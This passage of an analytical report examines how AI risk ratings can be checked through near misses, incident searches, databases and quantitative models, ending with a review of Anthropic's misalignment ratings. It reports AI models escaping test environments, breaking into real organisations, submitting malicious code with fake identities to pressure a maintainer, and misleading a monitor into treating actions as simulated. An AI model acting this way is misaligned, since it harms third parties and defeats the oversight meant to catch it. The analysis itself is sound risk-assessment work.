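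The record of outcomes may be incomplete too. A flaw missing from the government's catalogue may never have been attacked, or the attack may have gone unnoticed. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, proposes a way to estimate the probability that attackers have already exploited a given flaw. Although CVSS has been the default for over a decade, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) says no earlier study had compared the predictive value of several scoring systems on one shared set of real flaws.

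### What AI ratings lack

Of the 6,815 companies that S&P rated at the start of 2024, 130 defaulted during the year. S&P could compare these figures with four decades of results for the same grades. By contrast, AI developers rate a few models at a time on their own scales, often rewrite those scales, and replace the models within months. They also rarely publish exposure figures, such as how many hours a model worked without supervision.

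For catastrophic risks, there are no outcomes to compare with the ratings. Suppose "very low" meant a yearly chance of one in 10,000 and "low" meant one in 1,000. The chance of a year without a catastrophe would then be 99.99% under "very low" and 99.9% under "low". These chances are so close that we could not tell from a year without a catastrophe which rating was right.

Ratings of everyday government systems are easier to test because many departments use the same matrix and the harms are more common. Australian agencies could record each system's rating, its exposure and any incidents, and pool these records. Within a few years they might learn whether systems rated "medium" after mitigation cause less harm than those rated "high".

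Agencies would also have to settle what counts as an outcome. S&P counted 145 corporate defaults in 2024. Nearly 60% were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company gives its lenders much less than it promised. A definition that excluded these exchanges would leave about 59 defaults, with no change in how the companies behaved.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have led to the harm but did not. Near misses are usually more common than harms, so they can provide enough cases to count when disasters are too rare. METR (2026), for example, described two attacks on its own systems as near misses. In one, thieves stole a key and used up paid access to public AI models. In the other, attackers tried to reach internal data and failed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it spent more on security afterwards.

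Counting near misses can make risk seem to rise when a mitigation works at the last step. Suppose an AI agent tries to break into outside systems 20 times a year, and the developer records 10 break-ins and 10 near misses. The developer then adds a monitor, and the next year only two of 20 attempts succeed. Near misses have risen from 10 to 18, while break-ins have fallen from 10 to 2. The developer should therefore report both the number of attempts and the share that failed. If the number of attempts falls, the agent may be behaving better, and if a larger share fails, the protections have probably improved.

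One attempt of this kind happened in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first efforts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack did not succeed, so a count of successful attacks would omit it, but it is still strong evidence about what the model would attempt.

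Researchers can get many observations from one near miss by replaying it. Anthropic restarted the test from a particular point and found that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Differences that large would take years to show up in real incidents.

The results depend heavily on the scenario, however. Anthropic built several simulations based on earlier incidents:

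| Simulated scenario | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action during a hacking exercise | 82% of runs | 33% |
| Attempt to escape the test environment during other coding work | 59% | 0% |
| Copy of an attack by OpenAI's models | 0% | 0% |

Depending on the row, the newer model looks two and a half times safer, completely safe or no different. The company also doesn't know how often the conditions that provoked the harmful actions arise in real use, so nobody can convert these percentages into a yearly number of incidents. The percentages support the claim that Mythos 5.1 behaves better than Mythos 5, but they don't justify a particular level on a risk scale.

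### Anthropic's search for unauthorised access

The number of incidents an organisation knows about also depends on how hard it has looked. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. In these tests, a model has to find secret information on another machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some test machines connected.

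| Search | What Anthropic examined | Known incidents afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before 23 July | Routine checks | 0 |
| 23–24 July | 141,006 test runs | 3 |
| August | A set of transcripts that the first search had missed | 4 |
| Wider scan, published in September | About 481 million transcripts | 4 |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the first three incidents involved six test runs and three outside organisations. In one, four runs of the same exercise attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of customer or business records. In another, a malicious software package ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything. On 22 July, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it knew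 of no such incident, although the earliest had happened in January.

Anthropic found that January incident only in August, while it was collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. It had wanted to disclose the first three incidents quickly and had relied on an AI agent to search the records, but the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. For the wider scan, it narrowed 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million by looking for signs such as public web addresses, then had Claude review those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

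The larger search makes another big cluster of such incidents less likely, but it does not show that such incidents became rarer. The first search found one incident per 47,000 runs, and the wider scan found one per 120 million transcripts. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower because Anthropic added a huge number of transcripts from other work, where such break-ins were already less likely.

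The scan found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. But a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. AI reviewers may also miss the cases that matter most. When Anthropic tested a separate monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

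A better search can make a safer system look more dangerous. Suppose a company has 20 incidents one year and detects a quarter of them, then has 10 the next year and detects 90%. Its count rises from 5 to 9 although the real number has halved. To compare the two years, the company should also run the new search on the old transcripts. It can also hide invented incidents among the transcripts to see what share the search finds. Until an organisation has done something like this, readers should be cautious about an early report that it found no incidents. METR reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update.

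Further investigation can also change how an incident is classified. In July Anthropic considered the break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it described both as forms of misalignment. The Next Web reports that the company's misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low" in August. Someone checking that rating against the break-ins would have counted them differently in July and September.

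### Incident databases

Public databases provide a wider record of incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists several, including the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and describes MIT's own project, which classifies incidents and rates their severity. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs another, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD describes it as an automated monitor of media discourse, so what it counts depends on what journalists cover.

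Some entries record no harm. The monitor created one for Anthropic's August risk report, OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). The automated system classified the report as a "hazard", its category for events that could plausibly lead to harm, because no harm had materialised. Another hazard entry, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), is about a research experiment. A company that publishes its concerns can therefore have more entries than one that keeps them private.

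Other entries cover many events. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers more than 300 cases from July in which AI systems reportedly lied, ignored instructions or escaped their users' control, almost twice as many as in June. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK AI Security Institute funds, collected the cases. The number may have risen because AI systems behaved worse or because more people used them. The Hugging Face break-in also became public in July, which may have made people quicker to notice and report such behaviour.

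Entry dates can also create false trends. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the monitor, is dated 1 September, but the break-ins by Anthropic's models took place between April and July, and the company disclosed them on 30 July. A chart by entry date would place the break-ins after Anthropic had begun to tighten its controls, making the new controls look ineffective.

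Press interest also shifts from one subject to another. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of coverage while others decline or fluctuate. On the monitor's page, the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even though they seem to get more attention. This share would fall by a third if incident stories doubled while all AI news tripled, so a falling share doesn't by itself show that AI has become safer.

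To use a database as a check on a lowered rating, a reader can go through the entries as follows:

1. Keep only events that match the harm and the threat model in the rating, and remove hazards, experiments and commentary.
2. Merge entries about the same event, and split those that cover several.
3. Date each event by when it happened, not by when somebody reported it.
4. Divide by exposure, or at least find out whether use of the system grew.
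5. Look for anything that changed how many events came to light, such as a new reporting law, a famous case or a better search.

After these steps, too few events may remain to measure a rate. Even one event can matter, though, if the organisation lowered the rating because it believed such an event could not happen.

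## Putting numbers behind the levels

Catastrophes are too rare to count, but organisations can measure some of the steps that lead to them. For instance, nobody has a record of how often criminals use an AI model to shut down a power grid, but testers can measure how often the model helps with a simulated attack. A numerical risk model combines such measurements with estimates of the remaining steps. It produces a figure, such as incidents or dollars of damage a year, that an organisation can compare with the thresholds between its risk levels.

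Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapted the technique from industries such as nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks, and their procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a scenario by specifying the attacker, the target and the method.
2. Split it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the stages that must all succeed, and the damage from a success.
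3. Estimate each quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose evidence about the AI system, such as its scores on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how much a system with those scores would change each quantity, and how unsure they are.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every quantity from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the result could vary.

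A developer can then model a mitigation by changing the quantities it affects. This is impossible when experts give only one overall figure. In the MIT survey, Saeri and colleagues found that experts put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for all 24 risks even with mitigations, but these estimates have no separate steps that a developer could update after testing a safeguard.

### An invented example with ranges

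A company worries that criminals will use its AI model to break into medical clinics' computers and force the clinics to cancel treatment, so it adds a classifier that blocks requests for help with such attacks. The company's assessors give a best estimate for each quantity and a range they think is 90% likely to contain the true value.

| Quantity | Before the classifier | After the classifier |
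|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 400 (200–800) | 400 (200–800) |
| Share of attempts that get the model's help | 40% (27–60%) | 5% (1.25–20%) |
| Share of those that break into a clinic | 10% (3.3–30%) | 10% (3.3–30%) |
| Share of break-ins that stop treatment | 25% (12.5–50%) | 25% (12.5–50%) |
| **Incidents a year** | **4 (0.9–18)** | **0.5 (0.07–3.8)** |

The best estimates in the bottom row come from multiplication: 400 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 4 before, and 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.5 after. Multiplying the four lower limits, and then the four upper ones, would make the ranges too wide, because the assessors are unlikely to have erred in the same direction on everything. Before the classifier, each limit is the best estimate multiplied or divided by 2, 1.5, 3 and 2 respectively. If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the corresponding factor for the result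 is

exp(√[(ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2)²]) ≈ 4.6

The range therefore runs from 4 ÷ 4.6 to 4 × 4.6. The company has tested the classifier only briefly, so adding it increases the uncertainty about who gets help from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 4. This increases the uncertainty in the result from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 7.6.

On the company's scale, "medium" means 0.1 to 1 incident a year and "high" means 1 to 10, so the company lowers the rating from "high" to "medium". But the ranges for the old and new estimates overlap between 0.9 and 3.8 incidents a year. Under the same assumptions, there is a 29% chance that the true rate is still above 1, in which case the new rating is too low.

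Despite the overlap, the company can be confident that the risk fell, though it may still be unsure that "medium" is correct. Three of the four estimates are the same before and after, so an error in any of them changes both results by the same factor. If criminals make 800 attempts a year, for example, both results double and the ratio stays the same. Only the uncertainty about who gets help affects the ratio. The reduction is eightfold, with a 90% range from about 1.9-fold to 34-fold.

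This reasoning fails if the classifier also affects the other quantities. The few criminals who get past it may be unusually skilled and break into clinics 30% of the time instead of 10%. There would then be 1.5 incidents a year, a reduction of less than threefold, and the rating should have stayed at "high".

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

The fifth step of the procedure, turning a test score into a probability, relies largely on judgement. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They looked at one stage of an attack, in which a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company creates and installs malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at 25% without AI.

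The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five exercises from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking tasks. The fastest human teams took between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve them. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if its AI model could reliably solve that exercise but nothing harder. They had 15 minutes to estimate alone, discuss their answers and revise them. On average, they put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

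These figures come from very few people. Of 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers discarded answers from two people who had misunderstood the question. The rest still disagreed widely.

The experts also assumed that the group had full use of the model, so their estimates leave out safeguards. A developer could account for safeguards by estimating the probability that the group gets access. Suppose a model raises the group's chance from 25% to 50%, and a safeguard lets only one group in five use it for this purpose. The average chance is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 25% = 30%. The safeguard cuts the marginal risk by four fifths, from 25 percentage points to 5, but cuts the absolute risk by only two fifths, from 50% to 30%.

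### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI later built complete models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, publish one of them in detail. In this scenario, gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Without AI, the best estimates are

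10 gangs × 200 attempts each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The researchers calculated the 6.4% by multiplying the estimated chances of success at each stage. They thought a gang would get into the network in 60% of attempts, run its software in 50% of those cases, and so on through the remaining stages.

Several of the inputs are rough. The researchers estimated the number of gangs by taking about 700 criminal groups that rent ransomware and multiplying by a series of proportions, such as the proportion that attack companies of this size. This gave 10 gangs, with a range from 1 to 40. Three methods of estimating attempts per gang gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the researchers settled on 200. They also checked the total against a published figure for worldwide ransom payments of $813 million a year. If everyone in the trade earned as much as these gangs, the payments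 would be about $600 million, which is reasonably close.

Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 whom the researchers approached, then estimated how AI would change each quantity in this scenario. One scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, imitate five kinds of expert. It also rated the ransomware scenario, with these results for the yearly damage:

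| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best models of autumn 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Models that solve the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The upper limit in the first row is about 200 times the lower one. On a scale with borders at $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, that range would span four levels. The two rows overlap from $30 million to $1.75 billion, although the most likely value nearly doubles. As in the clinic example, we can't tell from the overlap whether better AI increases the damage, because the rows share some uncertainty, such as uncertainty about what it costs a company to recover.

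When Murray and colleagues compared averages, AI increased the damage in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one. The $103 million estimate with the 2025 models is close to the $102 million estimate without AI, but the two aren't directly comparable because the first is the peak of a lopsided distribution and the second is a simple product of best guesses.

In the other two, the 2025 models appeared to reduce the damage. This was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. But the experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the very high values that pull up an average. Narrower ranges could also lower a risk rating when the risk itself hasn't changed. In the clinic example, a best estimate of 4 incidents with a range of 0.9 to 18 gives an average of about 6.2. If the assessors became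 more confident and narrowed the range to 2 to 8, the average would fall to about 4.4.

The human experts predicted much larger increases in damage than the language model did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two largely agreed on probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%, but the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. A developer that switched from human to simulated experts between two assessments could therefore report a large fall in risk caused entirely by the switch.

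Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and their models assume that attackers have got past any safeguards. The models therefore can't yet be used to tell whether a particular safeguard justified a lower rating.

### Adding the conditions of release

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) directly includes one kind of mitigation by multiplying the expected harm by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers, lower if only trusted customers have access, and can be higher than 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its protections. This can capture a change that capability labels miss, such as OpenAI's decision about who may use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

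The multiplier is also the least certain part of the calculation. Anterola and colleagues chose all their values themselves, as illustrations, and consider the evidence on release conditions the weakest. Their evidence on total damage is stronger but still imprecise. They adopt an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. If a safeguard prevented $1 billion of damage a year, the world total would fall by 0.2%, too little to detect in such figures. Evidence that the safeguard worked would have to come from testing it directly.

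For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues applied the same method and found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold at all.

### The dispute over quantification

Supporters of numerical models argue that developers who measure only capabilities cannot know how much their mitigations reduce the risk. Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the actual increase is far smaller, its makers have to explain why, whereas a prediction that damage will grow "significantly" is hard to refute. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray and colleagues point to American aviation rules, under which failures that prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft makers can support such a figure with tests of individual parts and decades of flight records, but AI developers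 have nothing comparable.

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss risk tiers, which are levels of expected harm with a planned response for each. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend numerical estimates wherever modelling is possible, and think cybersecurity is a promising place to start because people already report many attacks. They also want developers to express a mitigation's effect in the same units as the risk. They warn that estimates for some other risks have "unacceptably large error bars". They doubt that anyone can yet put a number on the severity of losing control of an AI system, and consider damage to fundamental rights inherently hard to quantify. For such risks they would define tiers by scenarios, with the full disaster as the top tier and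 partial versions below.

This support for SaferAI's approach is not entirely independent, because the Oxford memo and SaferAI's cyber report share several authors. But the memo proposes a useful safety buffer for uncertain cases, which keeps a system near a border in the higher tier and is wider where measurement is poorer. The clinic company could apply this by requiring the whole 90% range, not just the best estimate, to lie below 1 incident a year before it lowers the rating to "medium". With a factor of 7.6, the best estimate would have to be about 0.13 or less. At 0.5, the rating would stay "high" until the company reduced the risk further or tested the classifier more thoroughly.

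Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) are more cautious in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company will accept, and observe that companies set limits on capabilities instead. They consider risk thresholds more principled because these refer to the harm itself, but say it is harder to tell reliably whether a system has crossed one. A company could use risk thresholds directly, by basing decisions on whether a system's estimated risk exceeds the threshold, or indirectly, by using risk estimates only to choose sensible capability thresholds and then basing decisions mainly on those. Koessler and colleagues favour indirect use for now. This would make capability thresholds less arbitrary, but it would not help someone judge a rating that a developer lowered after adding a safeguard, since safeguards do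 not change what the underlying model can do.

Critics can also argue that a precise number misleads people more than a label does. Readers tend to remember "$102 million" and forget that the number of gangs could be anywhere from 1 to 40. An official who says only that a risk is "high" does not suggest that anyone measured it. Expected damage can also hide the danger that matters most, because a certain loss of $100 million a year and a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected value.

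Numbers are also easy to adjust. If the clinic company's assessors had cut each of their four original estimates by 30%, every new figure would still have been within its range. But 0.7⁴ is about 0.24, so the result would have fallen from 4 incidents a year to 0.96, and the rating would have dropped from "high" to "medium" without the company installing anything.

These objections are strongest when every step is a guess, as may be the case for loss of control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still describes little stable scientific consensus in the field, and lists estimating severity and likelihood among its unsolved problems. But an official who writes only "medium" has also made assumptions about attackers and safeguards, and could adjust them just as easily without anyone noticing. If the clinic company publishes its table, outsiders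 can see that four estimates fell by 30% and ask why.

The dispute is mostly about absolute risk, but a reader of a revised rating needs to know how the risk has changed. A developer may not know how many people want to build a biological weapon, but it can test how many requests for help get past its old and new safeguards. It can then report the reduction as a range and admit that it does not know the total risk.

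### What to publish beside a label

A developer can make a label far more informative without publishing a full model. Four additions would cost little, because anyone who assigns a rating carefully has to think about them anyway. The clinic company could write the following:

- **Numerical borders.** "Medium" means between 0.1 and 1 incident a year in which an attacker uses our model to stop treatment at a clinic.
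- **A range.** Our best estimate is 0.5 incidents a year, and we think it 90% likely that the true figure is between 0.07 and 3.8. The range extends into "high".
- **The direction of movement.** The estimate was 4 a year before we added the classifier. We believe the risk fell by a factor of between 1.9 and 34, assuming that the classifier changes only how many attackers get help.
- **Evidence that would change the rating.** We will return to "high" if independent testers get help in more than 10% of attempts, or if three incidents occur within a year.

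The 10% follows from the table, because 400 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 is 1 incident a year, the border between the two levels. If the true rate were 0.5 incidents a year, three incidents in a year would happen only about 1% of the time.

Reporting the direction is most useful when the label stays the same, because outsiders can then see a reduction within the level.

Developers who cannot justify such narrow estimates can use coarser ones. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues that combines probability bands spanning orders of magnitude with severity levels from marginal to globally catastrophic. A developer could also publish the borders and the range while withholding details that would help an attacker, such as the stages of making a weapon. A developer that cannot give even a rough range can say so, name the step that the mitigation changes, and describe the test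 result that would make it withdraw the lower rating.

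## Checking Anthropic's revised ratings, step by step

Since 2025 Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that its models cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals or use methods their developers did not intend. The rating stayed at "very low" for about a year and rose to "low" in August 2026. The checks for a lowered rating also apply to a raised one, since a new definition, better evidence or greater caution can raise a rating even if the risk hasn't changed. If Anthropic later returns to "very low", readers will need to know why the rating rose in order to interpret the change.

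### The misalignment ratings

Anthropic (2025) first rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible" in a pilot report, using evidence up to 20 August 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic meant the models posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic used the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its April update on Claude Mythos Preview added a comparison with earlier models.

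| Date | Models | Name of the risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and later models within set limits | Sabotage | "Very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Alignment risk | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Alignment risk | "Very low" in one copy, "low" in another |
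| August 2026 | Mythos 5, the unreleased Model 2 and others, up to 15 July | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | "Low" |

These labels describe residual risk, which is the risk that remains with Anthropic's safeguards in place. Better monitoring could therefore lower the rating of an unchanged model, which could not happen with OpenAI's High and Critical labels. None of the ratings in the table includes a probability or a time period, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a numerical threshold between "very low" and "low", so readers can't calculate how much the risk would have to change for the label to change.

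The name of the risk also changed, from "sabotage" in the relevant chapter of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in its August successor. The new name is broader in ordinary English. It covers an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers because it is careless about how it completes a task, which few people would call sabotage. But the wider name may not explain the higher rating, because the 2025 definition that METR quotes covers autonomous actions that contribute to catastrophe, whether or not the model intends one. Careless break-ins could therefore have counted from the start. Anthropic could settle the question by rating Opus 4.6 under the August definition.

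The August rating also covers more models. The first four ratings each cover one or two, while the August rating covers every model the company was running, including one it used only internally. Total risk could therefore be higher even if no single model had become more dangerous.

### Changes within "very low"

Between the pilot report and February 2026, Anthropic released more capable models but kept the same label, though the risk could have grown without changing the label. METR (2026) reviewed the rating of Opus 4.6 using its own tests of the model and five passages Anthropic had withheld from the public version. It agreed with "very low but not negligible" but considered several of the supporting claims weak.

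In April, Anthropic said the risk was higher than before, although the label was the same. It said it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. It also believed there was an achievable way to improve significantly on at least the alignment failures it had found in Mythos Preview.

The higher risk in April is probably real. Anthropic compared the models itself, on one scale, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger. But it did not publish the size of the increase, and critics have questioned how well it could measure one. According to a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic concluded in its April update that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Anthropic argued that its tests would probably have detected a model that consistently pursued harmful goals. The post examines how reliable such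 tests are and suggests that the tests are not yet critical, because models of this kind seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that before any testing there is a 2% chance that a model consistently pursues harmful goals, and that harmless models always pass the tests. A model that passes then has a 1.4% chance of being harmful if the tests catch 30% of harmful models, and a 0.4% chance if they catch 80%. A company could therefore lower its estimate from 1.4% to 0.4%, and its rating with it, by improving its tests without changing the model. The risk itself would fall only if the company responded to a failed test by fixing the model or withholding it.

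The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows a simpler problem, which is that a rating can appear to change because of its wording. In one copy, Anthropic writes that its overall assessment "remains that risk is low". In another, apparently later copy, the same sentence says "very low". The April rating was "very low", so "remains" only makes sense in the first copy if "low" is a loose description rather than a separate level. The second wording is consistent with the earlier ratings, and the difference looks like a correction. A reader could therefore find a rise in the rating between the April update and the first copy, then a fall between the two copies, when neither change had anything to do with the models.

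Anthropic did mention a real change in the same sentence. It had made Fable 5 generally available, which created new pathways to harm.

### The argument behind the August rating

Anthropic raised the misalignment rating to "low" on 14 August. Its *Risk Report* (2026) of that month divides the argument into eight claims. In them, the report distinguishes known misalignment from misalignment the company may have missed, and pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour in general, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in certain situations.

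| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. Strong covert capabilities, roughly the skill to do harm unnoticed | Models are unlikely to have them |
| 2. Known misalignment | Expected harm is low |
| 3. Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive | Very unlikely |
| 4. Unknown misalignment that is severe but context-dependent | Expected harm is low |
| 5. Mitigation of catastrophes from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely to work |
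| 6. Mitigation of catastrophes from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely to work |
| 7. The list of threats the company considered | Sufficient |
| 8. Misalignment that somebody deliberately engineered | Risk is low |

One can read the claims as a sum of risks across kinds of misalignment. Each risk is roughly the chance that a model has that kind of misalignment and tries something catastrophic, multiplied by the chance that nobody stops it. Claims 2 to 4 concern the first factor, and claims 5 and 6 concern the second. Claim 1 supports the mitigations, because monitoring works better against models that are bad at hiding. Claim 7 is included because omitting a threat would make the sum too small.

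Anthropic has only moderate confidence that it could stop a pervasively misaligned model it had failed to recognise, so its argument depends heavily on claim 3, that such a model is very unlikely to exist. The company supports this claim with four separate lines of evidence. It says that its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the training the current models received each make it "somewhat unlikely".

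Whether those four judgements add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each figure is what one line of evidence would imply to somebody who started at 50%. In odds, these are 0.25 and 0.54. If the lines are independent, their odds multiply:

0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018, or a probability of about 1.8%

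If all four rest on the same underlying evidence, such as how models behave in tests they may recognise, they support a figure no lower than about 20%. If "somewhat likely" in claim 6 means a 60% chance that mitigation works, the chance that a model is pervasively misaligned and isn't stopped is between 0.7% and 8%, depending on how much the evidence overlaps. Anthropic's actual figures could be much lower, but readers have only the words, which people interpret very differently.

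Anthropic lists several limitations that could affect more than one claim. Its models might notice tests more often, or have stronger covert capabilities, than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly as models get bigger, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide.

### Whether the risk, the evidence or the caution changed

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating. In these incidents, its models broke into real organisations during tests. Yet the company wrote that its arguments would probably still support "very low", and that it chose "low" because it was less certain after the incidents.

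The risk itself had probably grown since February. Axios describes Model 2 as apparently more powerful than the Mythos models, and Fable 5 was by then available to the public. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems, which would give a misaligned model many more chances to do damage. But these changes were already under way in April and June, when Anthropic kept the label at "very low".

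The evidence changed more abruptly. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, so the incidents bear mainly on claims 2 and 5, about known misalignment and the measures against it. They showed that a tendency the company knew about could lead to real break-ins when a test environment was misconfigured, and that months could pass before anyone noticed. They are weaker evidence about hidden, pervasive misalignment.

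Some of this evidence applies to the old baseline too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the earliest incident, in January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated that model's risk as "very low but not negligible" in February, but didn't discover the break-in until August. A bridging check would show whether the company would now rate Opus 4.6 "low" as well. If so, the August rise is partly a correction. If it would still choose "very low", the rise reflects the newer models or how the company uses them.

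The company seems to have chosen the label out of caution. Suppose "very low" ended at a yearly chance of 0.1%, and the company's best estimate was 0.05% both before and after the incidents. If it was initially confident in that estimate to within a factor of 1.5, the top of its range was 0.075%, still inside "very low". If the incidents widened the factor to 4, the top of the range would be 0.2%. A company that wants the whole range to fit within a level, as the Oxford memo on risk tiers recommends for uncertain cases, would then choose "low" even though its best estimate hadn't changed.

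A rating raised out of caution can also reflect a higher estimate of risk. Under the assumptions of the clinic example, widening the range of values the company considers possible would raise their average from about 0.052% to 0.071%, because the wider range includes some much higher values. Someone deciding how much to spend on safeguards should use the higher average. But if a later investigation narrowed the range again, Anthropic could return to "very low" without making any model safer.

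Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents has changed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better. If the letter had been right, the incidents would have been a reason to fix the company's test environments but a poor reason to raise a misalignment rating.

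METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions after its comments. Mowshowitz, in a heading that appears to refer to this review, writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The review is useful support for the label, but it cannot confirm the facts behind the company's argument, because the reviewers had no other source for them.

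The August rise is best understood as a more cautious rating in response to new evidence, at a time when the risk was probably increasing anyway. It does not show that the risk jumped in August, and the earlier "very low" rating does not prove that February's models were a whole level safer.

### Non-novel chemical and biological weapons

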